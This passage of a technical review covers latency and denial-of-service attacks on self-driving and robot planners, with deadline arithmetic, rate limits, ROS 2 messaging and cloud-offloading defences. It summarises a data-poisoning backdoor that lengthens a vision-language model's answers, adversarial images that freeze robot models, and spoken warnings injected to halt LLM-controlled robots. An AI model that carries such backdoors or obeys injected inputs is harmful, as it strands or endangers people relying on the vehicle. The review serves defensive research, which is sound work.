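The 30% figure for the reflection backdoor comes from a rise in average answer length from 176.7 to 228.8 words. In that test, the backdoor worked on only 28% of the images with a reflection. If the other answers stayed the same length, the affected ones grew by about 186 words, roughly doubling in length. The success rate also depended on how much of the training data the attacker altered. With bicycle reflections, it rose from under 3% when 5% of the training images were altered to 71% when 20% were.

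Liu and colleagues measured the length of answers in words, not time. At 25 ms per token and about four tokens for every three words, even the normal answer would take around six seconds, which is too long for a vehicle to wait before avoiding an obstacle.

Han and colleagues recorded some answers that took more than 80 seconds on data-centre hardware while they were developing the attack, even though their prompt asked for a decision in one sentence. Asking for a short answer therefore does not guarantee one. The first 32 tokens alone took 2.5 to 3 seconds, longer than the 1.42 seconds that the car in the stopping-distance example could tolerate.

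A hard token limit bounds the delay. Gu and colleagues point out that when an attack reaches the limit, its slowdown factor depends largely on the ratio of the limit to the normal output length. Large factors are therefore hard to compare across systems. The video attack's factors also show why the number of tokens can grow by a larger factor than the running time. If both maximums came from the same test, text generation would normally take about 7% of the model's time, and video processing and other fixed work would take the rest.

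Alpamayo is the closest of these models to a complete driving planner because it outputs a path. Its latency rose linearly with the length of its reasoning, but doubling short reasoning would not necessarily cause a missed deadline. The attacker also had up to 100 attempts per case on recorded scenes. In a closed-loop simulation, Teymoorianfard and colleagues garbled each instruction at random, without searching for an effective version. This disrupted the car's path in 72% of runs with Alpamayo 1 and 48% with Alpamayo 1.5, and lengthened the reasoning less often. An attacker with access to the instruction could therefore do more by disrupting the path than by delaying it.

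With a simple filter that corrected spelling and removed stray characters, the attack's success rate at changing the content of Alpamayo 1's reasoning fell from 84% to 43%. The filter added almost no delay, but it would not protect against text or patterns in the camera's view.

Gu and colleagues treat the reflection backdoor as the only attack shown to increase computation in a robot or vehicle model of this kind. The Alpamayo results are another example, as are those of Han and colleagues, who provide stronger evidence of delay because they measured time directly.

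The harm from a slow answer depends on what the vehicle does in the meantime. *VLALagBench* (2026) relates slow inference to task failure through outdated observations, if the robot keeps moving, and lost time, if it pauses. If a language model chooses the route while a fast conventional planner avoids obstacles, a 10-second delay might cause only a missed turn. If the language model also decides when to brake, the same delay could cause a crash.

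### Planners that decide to stop

Denial of action stops a vehicle without slowing its computer. The planner finishes on time, but its plan keeps the vehicle where it is or makes it abandon a necessary manoeuvre.

In *Too Afraid to Drive* (2022), Wan, Shen and colleagues looked for what they called semantic denial of service in three planners from Apollo and Autoware. In this attack, someone makes the planner so cautious that the vehicle fails to complete its journey or performs much worse on it. They assumed the attacker could only add ordinary objects to the surroundings, such as cardboard boxes or parked bicycles, and could not block the road.

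The testing tool PlanFuzz distinguishes excessive caution from a sensible stop by using rules for situations in which added objects should not change the planner's decision. For example, a box beside the road should not make a car stop in a clear lane. PlanFuzz varied the objects and searched for cases that broke a rule. It found nine flaws. Seven could cause a permanent stop, one could keep the vehicle from its destination in some other way, and one could cause an emergency stop.

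One flaw came from a safety margin in Apollo's planner. It kept 0.4 m from every stationary obstacle, even those outside the lane, and treated the lane as blocked if the remaining width was less than the car's 2.11 m. In a 2.8 m lane with an obstacle just beyond each edge, the planner would count only 2 m as usable and stop, although the car would fit with about 35 cm to spare on each side. The calculation takes no longer than usual, and a faster computer would reach the same decision.

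Wan and colleagues demonstrated these attacks on old software versions, using simulation and recorded sensor data. They also describe traffic cones that held up a Waymo car for more than 10 minutes without blocking the road. This was not an attack, and Waymo did not publish the cause, but the incident suggests that excessive caution can also affect commercial vehicles.

### Freezing a model with an image or a warning

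Learned planners can fail in the same way. *FreezeVLA* (Wang, Li et al., 2025) altered camera images so that VLA models for robot arms stopped acting, whatever the user's instruction. The attack froze OpenVLA in 95.4% of cases, SpatialVLA in 73.3% and $\pi_0$ in 59.8%, an average of 76.2%. The attacker had full knowledge of the model and could change each colour value by up to 4 levels out of 255. Random noise of the same strength froze OpenVLA in 8.3% of cases and had no effect on the other two models.

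FreezeVLA does the opposite of the attacks that lengthen text. SpatialVLA and $\pi_0$ normally output a series of movements followed by an end token, and the altered image makes them produce the end token too early. It makes OpenVLA produce a "do nothing" token instead. The attack doesn't need extra computation in either case.

Wang and colleagues tested FreezeVLA only in simulation. They argue that the attack lasts because a frozen robot's camera keeps the same view, so the altered image continues to work. This argument applies less well to a moving vehicle, whose view keeps changing. If a car receives no new command, its controller may keep following the last planned path instead of stopping the car.

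Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots*, stopped simulated home robots with short spoken warnings. The attacker needed no knowledge of the model, only a way to get the words into the robot's audio input. The table gives the share of trials in which the robot chose to stop, using the most effective warnings and no defence:

| Model | One warning | Same warning three times | Three different warnings |
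|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 74.2% | 80.0% | 98.3% |
| Qwen3-VL | 70.0% | 43.3% | 90.0% |
| GPT-5-Nano | 64.6% | 59.4% | 95.6% |
| InternVL3.5 | 38.3% | 29.2% | 79.2% |

Repeating a warning often reduced its effect, while different warnings reinforced each other. Steinberg and Gal suggest that the models treat different warnings as independent evidence of an emergency, even though they all come from one attacker. Wording also mattered, with single warnings succeeding between 1.7% and 33.9% of the time across all models and defences. The headline figure of 98.3% applies to a strong attack on an undefended model.

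Adding a standing instruction to treat all audio as unreliable reduced the models' average stop rate from 67.6% to 11.7%. But Qwen3-VL then usually acknowledged the warning instead of continuing its task, so the attack still disrupted 98% of its trials. All four models also responded to fewer than 7% of genuine hazards, so a robot with this defense would probably ignore a person shouting that someone is in its way.

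The tests covered only the model's decisions, not a physical robot. A drone or car would be exposed to this attack only if its planner received speech from outside, for example through a microphone for spoken commands.

### Does denial of action count as denial of service?

Wan and colleagues, like Steinberg and Gal, call these attacks denial of service because the vehicle or robot stops doing its job. This fits the ordinary definition, since a passenger in a robotaxi that will not move has lost the service, however quickly the planner decided. Gu and colleagues exclude these attacks, which cause no extra computation, from their definition of latency attacks for that reason.

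This arguably makes the category too broad. A forged stop sign also halts a car, but most researchers would call that an attack on integrity because the software reaches a wrong conclusion. Denial of action is both an attack on integrity and a denial of service, since a bad decision causes the loss of service.

The cause matters more when choosing a defence. A fast enough computer would let an overloaded planner finish on time, but a planner that had decided to stop would still stop. Denial of action need not raise utilisation or reduce slack, so a deadline monitor can miss it. A rate limit would not block a single altered image, and a token limit would have no effect on an answer that was already too short.

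Qwen3-VL's repeated acknowledgements are a partial exception. Each one uses a decision that could have advanced the task, so the robot gets less done as warnings become more frequent. Limiting how often warnings reach the planner would reduce this loss but could hold back a genuine warning.

Defences against denial of action therefore have to check the decision or the evidence behind it. Developers can use rules like those in PlanFuzz to find excessive caution before release. Steinberg and Gal recommend verifying who is speaking before the words reach the model, and using separate safety systems that don't rely on a language model. A vehicle could also call for help if it remains stopped while its sensors detect a clear road. This would catch a planner that meets every deadline but keeps the vehicle stopped. The check should not make the vehicle drive on, because the planner may have stopped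 for something the sensors missed.

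## Do the published attacks make real systems miss deadlines?

Some published attacks make one stage of a pipeline hundreds of times slower. Whether the vehicle then misses a deadline depends mostly on the rest of the system. In their survey, Gu and colleagues give a simple formula relating that slowdown to missed deadlines.

### From a slow stage to a missed deadline

Suppose a pipeline normally takes a time $T$, and one stage accounts for a fraction $f$ of it. That stage takes $fT$ and everything else takes $(1-f)T$. If an attack makes the stage $A$ times slower and leaves the rest unchanged, the new total is

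$$(1-f)T + AfT = T\,[1 + f(A-1)]$$

The whole pipeline therefore becomes $1 + f(A-1)$ times slower. It misses a deadline $D$ only if the new total exceeds $D$, which requires

$$A > 1 + \frac{D/T - 1}{f}$$

For a pipeline that normally takes 40 ms and has a deadline of 100 ms:

| Stage's share of normal time | Stage's normal time | Slowdown needed to miss the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 ms | More than 31 times |
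| 10% | 4 ms | More than 16 times |
| 25% | 10 ms | More than 7 times |
| 50% | 20 ms | More than 4 times |

In every row, the attacker has to add more than the pipeline's normal slack of 60 ms. A slowdown factor means little without the normal latency. When DeepSloth forced a partly cloud-based image classifier to send nearly every image to the cloud, average latency rose to about 11 ms on each of two image collections. That was 22 times the normal 0.5 ms on one collection, but only 1.5 times the normal 7.4 ms on the other.

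SlowTrack, the first attack on tracking, made the tracking stage 454 times slower on average but the whole camera pipeline only 28 times slower. If the attack slowed only the tracking stage, tracking normally took about 6% of the pipeline's time.

*TrackShield* (2026) measured SlowTrack again on a Jetson AGX Orin with a different set-up. Tracking time rose from 3.3 to 139.9 ms, a factor of 43, and the pipeline became about 4.5 times slower. These figures imply that the pipeline normally takes about 40 ms, of which tracking takes 8%. For a 50 ms deadline, the formula gives a threshold of about a fourfold slowdown in tracking, and the attack made the pipeline miss every deadline. The researchers used 50 ms instead of the usual 33 ms because the pipeline already took longer than 33 ms without an attack.

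The formula assumes that the stages run one after another. If a camera branch takes 40 ms, a parallel lidar branch takes 70 ms, and the planner waits for both, an attacker must add more than 30 ms to the camera branch to delay the planner. The formula also works best for a single frame. A pipeline that meets the deadline on average can still miss it on crowded frames, so an attacker may need a smaller slowdown at a busy junction.

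Most researchers measure only the detector or the perception stages, which makes the effect on the vehicle look larger than it is. The strongest Groundswell pattern added 26 ms to a detector that normally takes 15 ms. He and Shi measured a vehicle that took 522 ms on average to get from perception to decision, and the same delay would add 5% to that time.

### Ceilings, caps and what happens next

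An attack can slow a stage only up to a limit. YOLOv5 makes 25,200 guesses per image, so NMS can receive at most that many candidates. In the Overload tests, Chen and colleagues produced more than 20,000 false objects in over 90% of images with YOLOv5s. A perfect version of their attack would therefore increase the number of comparisons by at most about 60%. TrackFlood also reached a limit. When Gu and colleagues doubled the permitted change to each colour value from 16 to 32 levels, YOLO26's total detections, false and real, rose only from 88 to 98 per frame, and the slowdown with ByteTrack barely changed, from 3.08 to 3.10 times. If the maximum slowdown is below the threshold in the formula, even a perfectly designed attack cannot cause a missed deadline.

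For models that generate text, a configured limit on output length usually caps how much an attack can slow them down. Gu and colleagues cite a study in which 1,370 of 1,455 public translation models had a limit of 500 to 600 tokens, far above the length of a typical translation. These high limits allowed much of the slowdown an attacker could cause.

A cap or timeout can also make a system lose data instead of running late. AESOP is an attack on systems that chain several models together. When the target system used batching, small buffers and confidence thresholds as defences, it either processed far fewer inputs or discarded 96.7% of its data. On a vehicle, the discarded data might include the only frames that show a pedestrian.

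An attack's effects accumulate in stages that keep information between frames. In the *TrackShield* tests, SlowTrack raised the average number of objects in the tracker's memory from 20.5 to about 1,678. The slowdown of a single frame doesn't measure this buildup, so Gu and colleagues recommend also reporting the backlog, the longest run of missed deadlines and the time the system takes to recover.

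An attack on one stage can make another stage miss its deadline. Suppose a detector and a lane-finding network share a processor, and each normally needs 30 ms in every 100 ms. If an attack triples the detector's time, the two together need 120 ms, and the lane finder may be late even though its own workload hasn't changed. GateDrain delayed other users of a shared cloud service in the same way.

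The harm depends on what the vehicle does with a late result. In simulation with Baidu's Apollo software, SlowTrack caused crashes in about 95% of runs, compared with about 30% for earlier attacks. A vehicle that stopped safely whenever perception was late would avoid many of those crashes, but the attacker could then strand it. The tracker can also reduce the effect of an attack, since it keeps predicting where an object is when the detector briefly loses it. One earlier study found that an attack on detection may need to succeed in over 98% of cases before it changes the tracker's output.

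Few attack papers report the stage's share of normal time, the deadline, the ceiling and the fallback together. A reader needs all four to work out whether a tenfold slowdown would endanger a vehicle or go unnoticed.

### EVADE's case against the attacks on NMS

In *Latency NMS Attacks* (2025), Monteuuis, Chen and Petit introduced EVADE, a framework for testing attacks on NMS under realistic conditions, and concluded that the attacks are "just fantasy" in their current form.

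They tested four attacks with public code: Daedalus, Phantom Sponges, Beyond PhantomSponges and Overload. Daedalus was designed to cause false detections by shrinking boxes so that NMS doesn't remove them as duplicates, but it also gives NMS more work. Beyond PhantomSponges refines the earlier Phantom Sponges. The tests covered seven hardware platforms, three image datasets, three file formats for installing a model and 15 YOLO models, including versions converted to 8-bit numbers, a common way to make a network run faster on a small computer. In total, the researchers generated 114 sets of attack images.

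According to Gu and colleagues, the attacks coped with some changes much better than others:

| What changed after the attacker made the pattern | Did the attack still work? |
|---|---|
| YOLO version or model size | No |
| Image dataset | No for Phantom Sponges and Beyond PhantomSponges, even between two driving datasets |
| File format | Yes |
| Conversion to 8-bit numbers | Yes for Overload |

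Attack patterns made from one driving dataset can fail on another, which is a serious problem for anyone planning a real attack. Phantom Sponges and its successor use one fixed pattern for every image, which suits a sticker on a lens. But if a pattern made with images from one set of roads fails on another, the attacker also needs good images of the place where the victim will drive.

Monteuuis and colleagues gave NMS increasing numbers of artificial candidate boxes and timed it on different hardware. They compared the results with time budgets of 100 to 500 ms for driving and other applications. On a GPU, NMS exceeded these budgets only with more candidates than a YOLO model could produce. On a CPU, NMS could take two seconds with the maximum of about 25,000 candidates from YOLOv5, but it stayed below 500 ms with the maximum of about 8,000 from YOLOv8.

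The researchers also tried three defences. Without a defence, the attacks left between 152 and 300 boxes per image after NMS. A limit of 10 detections reduced this to between 6 and 8. PDM-Pure, which uses an image-generating model to clean up altered images, reduced it to 5, the same as for unaltered images. JPEG compression was nearly as good with the small YOLOv8n model, although Overload still left 55 boxes. It was less reliable with YOLOv12n, where Daedalus left 64 boxes.

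Monteuuis and Petit also co-wrote DetStorm and CP-FREEZER, which caused some of the longest delays in this field, so they evidently don't dismiss latency attacks in general. EVADE is independent of the four attacks it tested, but it is a weaker check on its authors' own work. It left out DetStorm because the code was not public, although two of its three authors had co-written the DetStorm paper. EVADE argued that DetStorm would share the weaknesses of Phantom Sponges but did not test this.

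### Replies to EVADE

Gu and colleagues accept that a reported slowdown depends heavily on the model and its settings, but they dispute how widely EVADE's conclusions apply. They also have a stake in the question, since Zonghua Gu co-wrote the TrackFlood and TrackShield papers.

Monteuuis and colleagues timed NMS with artificial boxes and then calculated whether real attacks could exceed the budgets, rather than timing every attack on every platform. Because they timed only NMS, their hardware result could miss delays elsewhere in the software. Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Can't Slow Me Down*, found that part of the delay comes from moving data between the graphics processor and the main processor, so a more powerful graphics processor would not remove all of it.

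Wang and colleagues report that their defence, which retrains the detector to resist false objects, raised the speed of a Jetson Orin NX under attack from 13 to 43 frames a second. Without the defence, each frame took about 77 ms. That is within EVADE's budgets, but with a camera running at 30 frames a second, utilisation would be 2.3. If the software queued every frame, its results would fall another 1.3 seconds behind with each second of driving, and a budget for a single image doesn't account for that backlog.

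The choice of deadline largely determines whether these attacks appear to succeed:

| Attack and hardware | Average time under attack | 33 ms deadline | 100 ms deadline | 500 ms deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groundswell on YOLOv5s, RTX 3090 | 41 ms | Missed | Met | Met |
| Attack in *Can't Slow Me Down*, Jetson Orin NX | 77 ms | Missed | Met | Met |
| SlowTrack, Jetson AGX Orin | About 180 ms | Missed, even without an attack | Missed | Met |
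| Overload on YOLOv5s, Jetson NX | Over 200 ms | Missed | Missed | Met |
| DetStorm with a tracker, RTX 2080 Ti | 1,790 ms | Missed | Missed | Missed |

A vehicle with a 500 ms limit for perception could tolerate most of these attacks, as long as it skipped old frames. The fast drone in the stopping-distance example has a limit of 180 ms, so 500 ms would be far too long.

The DetStorm result is hard to reconcile with EVADE. NMS accounted for 41% of the latency across the DetStorm tests. If that share also applied to the RTX 2080 Ti, NMS alone took about 0.7 seconds, which is more than EVADE's analysis allows on a graphics processor. Perhaps the DetStorm software ran part of NMS on the main processor or used a slower version of NMS. Testing DetStorm with EVADE's software would resolve the discrepancy.

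Gu and colleagues also object that EVADE counts boxes after NMS, although the amount of work NMS does depends on how many candidates enter it. The limit of 10 detections therefore reduces the tracker's load but doesn't necessarily make NMS faster. It would also discard real objects on a crowded street.

This objection weakens EVADE's finding that attacks rarely transfer between models less, because most of these attacks try to create boxes that survive NMS. If they had succeeded against a different model, the number of boxes after NMS should have risen as well.

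Poor transfer may be a smaller obstacle than it appears. Chen and colleagues, who studied an attack at an intersection, point out that an attacker could buy or rent the same kind of vehicle and reverse-engineer its perception software, as researchers have done with Tesla's Autopilot. If a whole fleet runs the same model, the attacker could reuse one pattern against many vehicles until the manufacturer replaces that model. *Steal Now and Attack Later*, a 2024 attack, also produced false objects in several detectors and in Google's image-recognition service without knowledge of the target model, for less than a dollar per image. However, that result measures the number of false objects, not processing time on a vehicle's computer.

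EVADE also tested its defences against attackers who had not adapted to them. In the GateDrain tests, attackers who did adapt defeated all 12 of the simple image filters tested, including JPEG compression. This is only indirect evidence, because GateDrain lowers a classifier's confidence and does not flood NMS, but it is a good reason not to rely on a filter that has been tested only against attacks that don't adapt to it.

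EVADE is also narrow in scope, since all 15 models belong to the YOLO family and the tests did not cover trackers, the merging of data from several vehicles, or message floods. TrackFlood works against detectors without NMS, and the message flood that Tine and colleagues tested required no knowledge of a neural network. EVADE is good evidence that a stranger with a fixed pattern would struggle to delay a random car through NMS, but it provides little evidence about these other attacks.

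### Attacks outside the laboratory

One evening in July 2025, 50 people went to a long dead-end street in San Francisco and each ordered a Waymo robotaxi at the same time. The cars piled up in the street, and Waymo disabled rides until the next morning, according to *A San Francisco 'tech prankster' got 50 Waymos ordered onto the same street* (Hong, 2026). Bedigan (2025) reported in *The Independent* that Riley Walz, a software engineer, made the stunt public in October and called it the first "WAYMO DDOS". A DDoS, or distributed denial of service, is an attack that comes from many sources at once.

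This was a real flood of requests to a commercial self-driving service, but it affected dispatch, the system that assigns cars to passengers. Fifty requests are a trivial load for a web server, and they caused trouble only because each one sent a car to the same dead-end street. Neither Bedigan nor Hong reports that the cars' neural networks ran late, and a faster onboard computer would not have helped. Each person made only one valid request, so a per-customer limit would have let all 50 through.

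Laboratory research hasn't shown a neural network running late on a production vehicle in traffic either. Gu and colleagues compare 13 attacks on perception and state that none was a full on-road deployment. The closest experiments either ran recorded data on a test vehicle's computer or used a real projector and camera and measured the delays afterwards. Tine and colleagues did flood a commercial device in a moving car, but its warning program didn't use a neural network.

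None of this evidence documents a flood that delayed inference on a production car or commercial drone, but it doesn't rule one out. The evidence comes from research papers and news reports on robotaxis, which could miss cases found in vulnerability databases, accident investigations, and reports on drones and in-vehicle networks. Investigators may also be unable to distinguish deliberate overload from a crowded scene or a software fault unless the vehicle recorded how long each stage took and what its sensors received.

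## Do rate limits keep the control loop on time?

A rate limit restricts how many inputs a source can send. The usual design is a token bucket, a counter that gains $r$ tokens a second up to a maximum of $b$. Each input uses one token, and the software discards inputs that arrive when the bucket is empty. A full bucket lets $b$ inputs through at once, and after that the refill rate sets the pace. In any period of $t$ seconds, the number of inputs that pass is therefore at most

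$$b + rt$$

A computer that needs 20 ms per input and receives 30 camera frames a second has a utilisation of 0.6. Suppose a rate limit accepts 5 inputs a second, with a burst of 3, from an outside source such as another car. However many inputs that source sends, it adds at most 5 × 0.02 = 0.1 in the long run, so utilisation stays at or below 0.7.

The burst can still delay a frame. If three outside inputs arrive just before a camera frame and the queue is first-in-first-out, the frame waits about 60 ms. The next four frames wait about 47, 33, 20 and 7 ms while the computer catches up. The bucket refills in 0.6 seconds, and then the attacker can send another burst. A car with 1.4 seconds to spare could tolerate a 60 ms delay, but that is a third of the limit for the fast drone in the stopping-distance example.

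Engineers therefore have to base the burst size on the slack. If each frame must be finished before the next one arrives, the slack is 13 ms, but a single outside input takes 20 ms. No rate limit that admits outside inputs could guarantee that deadline in a shared queue. Camera frames would have to run on their own processor or interrupt other work.

An attacker can also pose as several sources, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. Ten false identities, each with the same allowance, could send 50 inputs a second and push utilisation to 1.6, so the backlog would grow by 0.6 seconds every second. Even three could be enough to crash the drone, although they would raise utilisation only to 0.9. By sending their bursts together, they could put 180 ms of work ahead of a frame, which is the drone's entire limit.

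A single token bucket shared by all outside sources would limit their total traffic no matter how many identities the attacker had. But the attacker could then use up the tokens that genuine sources need.

Neither kind of bucket stops work amplification, nor does any other filter that counts inputs. If each of the five permitted inputs took 80 ms instead of 20 ms, one identity would be enough to bring utilisation to 1.0. In their survey, Gu and colleagues give this as the reason to defend against latency attacks at the model and the service that runs it, rather than at the network edge.

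### Discarding packets early

A rate limit inside a program can't prevent receive livelock, in which the processor spends all its time accepting packets. Small control computers are especially vulnerable. *Differentiating Network Flows for Priority-Aware Scheduling of Incoming Packets* (2022) warns that if they use standard network software, heavy traffic can delay their real-time tasks almost indefinitely.

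One remedy is to let the network hardware collect several packets before it interrupts the processor. *Real-Time Aware IP-Networking for Resource-Constrained Embedded Devices* (2024) tested this with waiting times of 0.8 to 3.2 ms. In a flood of 5,000 packets a second, batching prevented 93% of interrupts and cut the extra load from about 15% of processor time to about 3%, but packets arrived slightly later and in larger groups.

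The software still has to process every packet, even when there are fewer interrupts. *Interrupting Real-Time IoT Tasks* (2021) flooded two small processors and found that handling packets in full disturbed critical tasks more than the interrupts alone did. *Differentiating Network Flows* therefore proposes sorting packets by priority as they arrive, so that a flood on one connection does not delay an important one.

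The system also has to detect the overload quickly. *Detecting and Mitigating Network Packet Overloads on Real-Time Devices in IoT Systems* (2021) points out that counting interrupts works only if all packets take a similar time to process. Waiting for a queue to overflow avoids that problem, but a long queue takes longer to fill, which delays the alarm.

### Queue settings in ROS 2

Programs in ROS 2 exchange messages on named topics. A publisher sends messages on a topic, and any number of subscribers receive them. ROS 2's *Quality of Service settings* describes how developers can control this exchange. Several settings matter in a flood:

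| Setting | What it does | Weakness in a flood |
|---|---|---|
| History and depth | Keeps the last few messages, or all of them | False messages can push out genuine ones |
| Reliability | Resends lost messages, or doesn't | Resending adds traffic |
| Deadline | Reports a gap between messages that is too long | Detects too few messages, not too many |
| Lifespan | Discards messages above a certain age | Genuine messages can expire while they wait behind false ones |

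None of the settings caps the number of messages per second. The recommended profile for sensor data does not resend lost messages and uses a shorter queue than the default.

Zenoh, a newer alternative to the messaging layer that ROS 2 normally uses, does offer such a cap. A tutorial from ZettaScale, the company behind Zenoh, shows how to reduce the rate of one topic on a Wi-Fi link. That limit applies to outgoing messages, so it saves capacity on the link but would not restrain an attacker who runs other software. A limit at the receiver would, but only after the network has carried the unwanted messages, as ROS developers note in the forum discussion *Rate Control Subscription*.

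A developer in the same discussion warns that dropping readings can distort a signal. If a force sensor takes 1,000 readings a second and the software keeps one in ten, the remaining readings can represent vibrations only up to 50 Hz. A faster vibration would look like a slow one that doesn't exist, and a controller might respond to it. To prevent this, the software has to smooth the signal before dropping readings.

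Rate limits on a program's messages also don't cover the messaging layer's own traffic. That layer is usually the Data Distribution Service (DDS). According to *The Three Dimensions of ROS 2 Middleware* (2026), DDS control messages compete with application data for bandwidth and processor time, and neither has priority.

### How a slow subscriber holds back a publisher

Much of that control traffic comes from reliable delivery. Lee, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Latency Analysis of the Data Distribution Service in ROS 2*, describe how it works:

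1. The publisher sends a message and keeps a copy.
2. It regularly tells subscribers the number of the latest message.
3. Each subscriber replies with a list of anything it has missed.
4. The publisher resends the missing messages.

Losing a few packets can make DDS resend many. A 64 KB message needs about 43 network packets of 1.5 KB, and if one is lost, DDS may resend all of them. If 1% of packets are lost at random, about 35% of these messages need resending. Lee and colleagues recommend keeping each DDS message small enough to fit in one packet.

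If one subscriber is slow to confirm receipt, the stored copies fill the publisher's memory, and it can't send new messages to anyone. This is called backpressure. Puwar and Thangaraju (2026), in *Adaptive Bridge*, measured it with a publisher that sent 30 laser scans a second to two subscribers, one representing collision avoidance over a good connection and the other representing a remote display over a simulated bad wireless link.

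| Average packet loss to the remote display | Scans published per second | 95th-percentile latency for collision avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0 | 0.95 ms |
| 2.3% | 21.4 | 15.0 s |
| 7.1% | 21.4 | 11.7 s |
| 9.2% | 19.2 | 15.0 s |

The median latency stayed at about 1 ms throughout, so a monitor that tracked only the median would have missed delays of 15 seconds.

Adaptive Bridge is a program that receives each scan and republishes it through two publishers, one for critical subscribers and one for the rest. With it, the original publisher kept publishing 30 scans a second, and the 95th-percentile latency for collision avoidance was 1.55 ms at every level of loss. The extra step added about 0.4 ms of latency, and if the program failed, both subscribers would stop receiving scans.

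Adaptive Bridge uses a token bucket to reduce the remote display from 10 scans a second to 3 when its link is poor. Puwar and Thangaraju also tested the bridge without this adjustment, and the latency for collision avoidance was practically the same, at 1.57 ms. Separating the subscribers had solved the latency problem, and the tighter rate limit only saved bandwidth.

The 15-second delays also depended on the DDS implementation. With Cyclone DDS, the publisher paused when memory was full instead of building up a backlog. Collision-avoidance latency stayed near 1 ms even without the bridge, but the publisher produced fewer scans.

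Puwar and Thangaraju simulated a bad link between software containers and did not test an attack or a real robot. An intruder could perhaps cause the same backpressure by joining as a slow subscriber. *SROS2* (2022) notes that, by default, DDS lets any program join without proving its identity. ROS 2's optional security prevents this. *Robot Operating System 2* (2022) explains that this security uses digital signatures to establish identity and then a shared key to encrypt messages, which takes much less computation than the signatures do.

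Messages sent before the identity check need protection too. Pardo-Castellote (2021), in *DDSSEC12-94*, reported that attackers could amplify a flood by exploiting the process DDS programs use to find each other. Version 1.2 of the DDS security standard added a way to protect these messages with a secret that the programs share in advance.

### Why identity checks must be cheap

A per-source rate limit works only if the receiver knows who sent each message. If the software deducts tokens before checking identity, an attacker can impersonate a genuine car and use up its allowance. If the software checks identity first, the attacker can instead flood the identity check with messages.

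Jin and Papadimitratos (2020), in *DoS-resilient Cooperative Beacon Verification for Vehicular Communication Systems*, simulated such a flood. Cars typically broadcast their position and speed 10 times a second and sign each message. If checking a signature takes 4 ms, a receiver can check 250 messages a second, but 30 nearby cars already send 300. An attacker can add false messages with random bytes in place of a signature. These messages take almost no computation to produce, but the receiver takes just as long to check them.

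Four simulated attackers together sent 1,000 false messages a second, four times as many as the receiver could check. With ordinary signature checks for new senders, the receiver confirmed the identities of only a few of its 60 neighbours in 70 seconds. Discarding messages that had waited in the queue for one second didn't help, because most of the genuine ones were discarded too.

Jin and Papadimitratos combined two methods that take less computation. Each message carries a short code made with a secret key, and the sender reveals the key in its next message, 0.1 seconds later. The receiver can then check the code in microseconds, but only if it has already verified one signature from that sender. To find genuine new senders sooner, cars also share which messages they recently verified, and receivers check the signatures of those senders first.

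With both methods, the receiver confirmed all its neighbours within three seconds, even when it lost 60% of their messages. That is a large improvement, but a car at 15 m/s travels 45 m in three seconds. The 0.1-second wait for a key would also take more than half of the fast drone's limit.

Other shortcuts help less in an attack. *SALT-V* (2025) notes that checking signatures in batches, for example, reduces the average computation per message, but total computation still grows with the number of messages. Stronger signatures could make the problem worse. *Pseudonym Scheme Based on Hybrid Certificates for Security Credential Management System* (2026), which prepares vehicle certificates for quantum-resistant signatures, notes that signatures with higher security levels usually take longer to check.

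A valid signature doesn't rule out false identities either. To prevent tracking, cars sign with short-lived certificates, called pseudonyms, that hide their identity. *The Key to Intelligent Transportation* (2016) warned that a compromised car could request pseudonyms from several issuers and appear as several cars at once. *Scaling Pseudonymous Authentication for Large Mobile Systems* (2019) describes an issuing system that gives each car only one valid pseudonym at a time. An attacker would then need the credentials of ten cars to get ten rate-limit allowances.

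### Limits in front of a shared model

Limits can also be applied at the entry to the model, where they count only the requests that will use it. *Token Management in Multi-Tenant AI Inference Platforms* (2026) tested this on a shared language-model service that could process 16 requests at once. Without limits, the queue grew to 34 requests and latency kept rising. With limits, the service refused excess low-priority requests and told senders when to retry, so no queue formed. A vehicle can't wait and retry with the same camera frame, so it needs a fallback output for when a request is refused.

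Some proposed driving systems run a small model on the vehicle and send selected frames to a larger model in the cloud. *Denial of Deadline* (Tavori, Sela and colleagues, 2026) simulated an attack on a system that used the cloud's results only if they arrived within 250 ms. About 4,000 valid requests, sent in three short bursts, raised the 99th-percentile latency of other users' requests from 92 ms to 2 seconds. The cloud service added servers when demand rose, but they took time to start, and the attacker sent each new burst only after the service had released them.

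The vehicle's own model kept producing results on time, but they were less accurate. Replaying the delays on recorded driving video reduced tracking quality by an average of 7.0 points on HOTA, a 100-point scale. The drop ranged from 2.0 points in the least affected parts of the video to 18.7 in the most affected. A steady flood did less harm than bursts with the same average rate, so limiting only the average rate would not be enough. Tavori and colleagues did not test rate limits and leave open the question of when such limits could guarantee accuracy.

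### GateDrain

The GateDrain attack overloads a shared model by making ordinary images look doubtful, without any extra requests from the attacker's devices. In *GateDrain*, Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026) tested it on a system where each device runs a small image classifier and sends doubtful images to a larger one in the cloud. An image counts as doubtful if the probabilities of the small classifier's top two guesses differ by less than 72 percentage points. An image with guesses of 90% and 5% stays on the device, while one with 80% and 15% goes to the cloud.

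The attacker alters images to bring the two probabilities closer together. When the attacker had full knowledge of the small model and could change each colour value by up to 8 levels out of 255, the share of images sent to the cloud rose from 46.3% to 99.9%.

To see how this affected other users, the researchers simulated a queue using processing times measured on real hardware. The cloud model took 27.4 ms per image, and 50 clients each processed one image a second. Normally, about 23 images a second reached the cloud, for a utilisation of 0.63. If half the clients were attackers, the number rose to

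$$25 \times 0.46 + 25 \times 1 \approx 36.5$$

images a second, and utilisation reached 1.0. A limit of one image per client per second would have let all of them through.

The harm to other users depended on when images arrived:

| Arrival pattern | 99th-percentile latency, no attack | Under attack | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular, all clients at the same instants | 757 ms | 1,712 ms | 2.26 times |
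| Batches of four | 302 ms | 1,643 ms | 5.44 times |
| Random | 166 ms | 1,737 ms | 10.46 times |
| Regular, clients at different instants | 133 ms | 1,702 ms | 12.8 times |

Latency under attack was similar in every case because the queue held only 64 images, and clearing a full queue takes 64 × 27.4 ms, or about 1.75 seconds. The increase varied mainly because normal latency did. When the system had spare capacity, with 30 images arriving each second in total instead of 50, the same attack raised latency by a factor of only 1.6.

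Attackers with less knowledge did almost as well. An attacker who could see only whether an image went to the cloud got 88.5% of images sent there, with up to 31 attempts per image. A single fixed pattern achieved 78.8%. An attacker free to choose the images wouldn't have to alter any, because a set of eight ordinary images would include a doubtful one 99% of the time. Even a perfect detector of altered images would therefore not stop the overload.

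### Bounded Escalation

Gu and colleagues' defence, Bounded Escalation, limits the images that devices send to the cloud instead of all the images they process. It has four parts:

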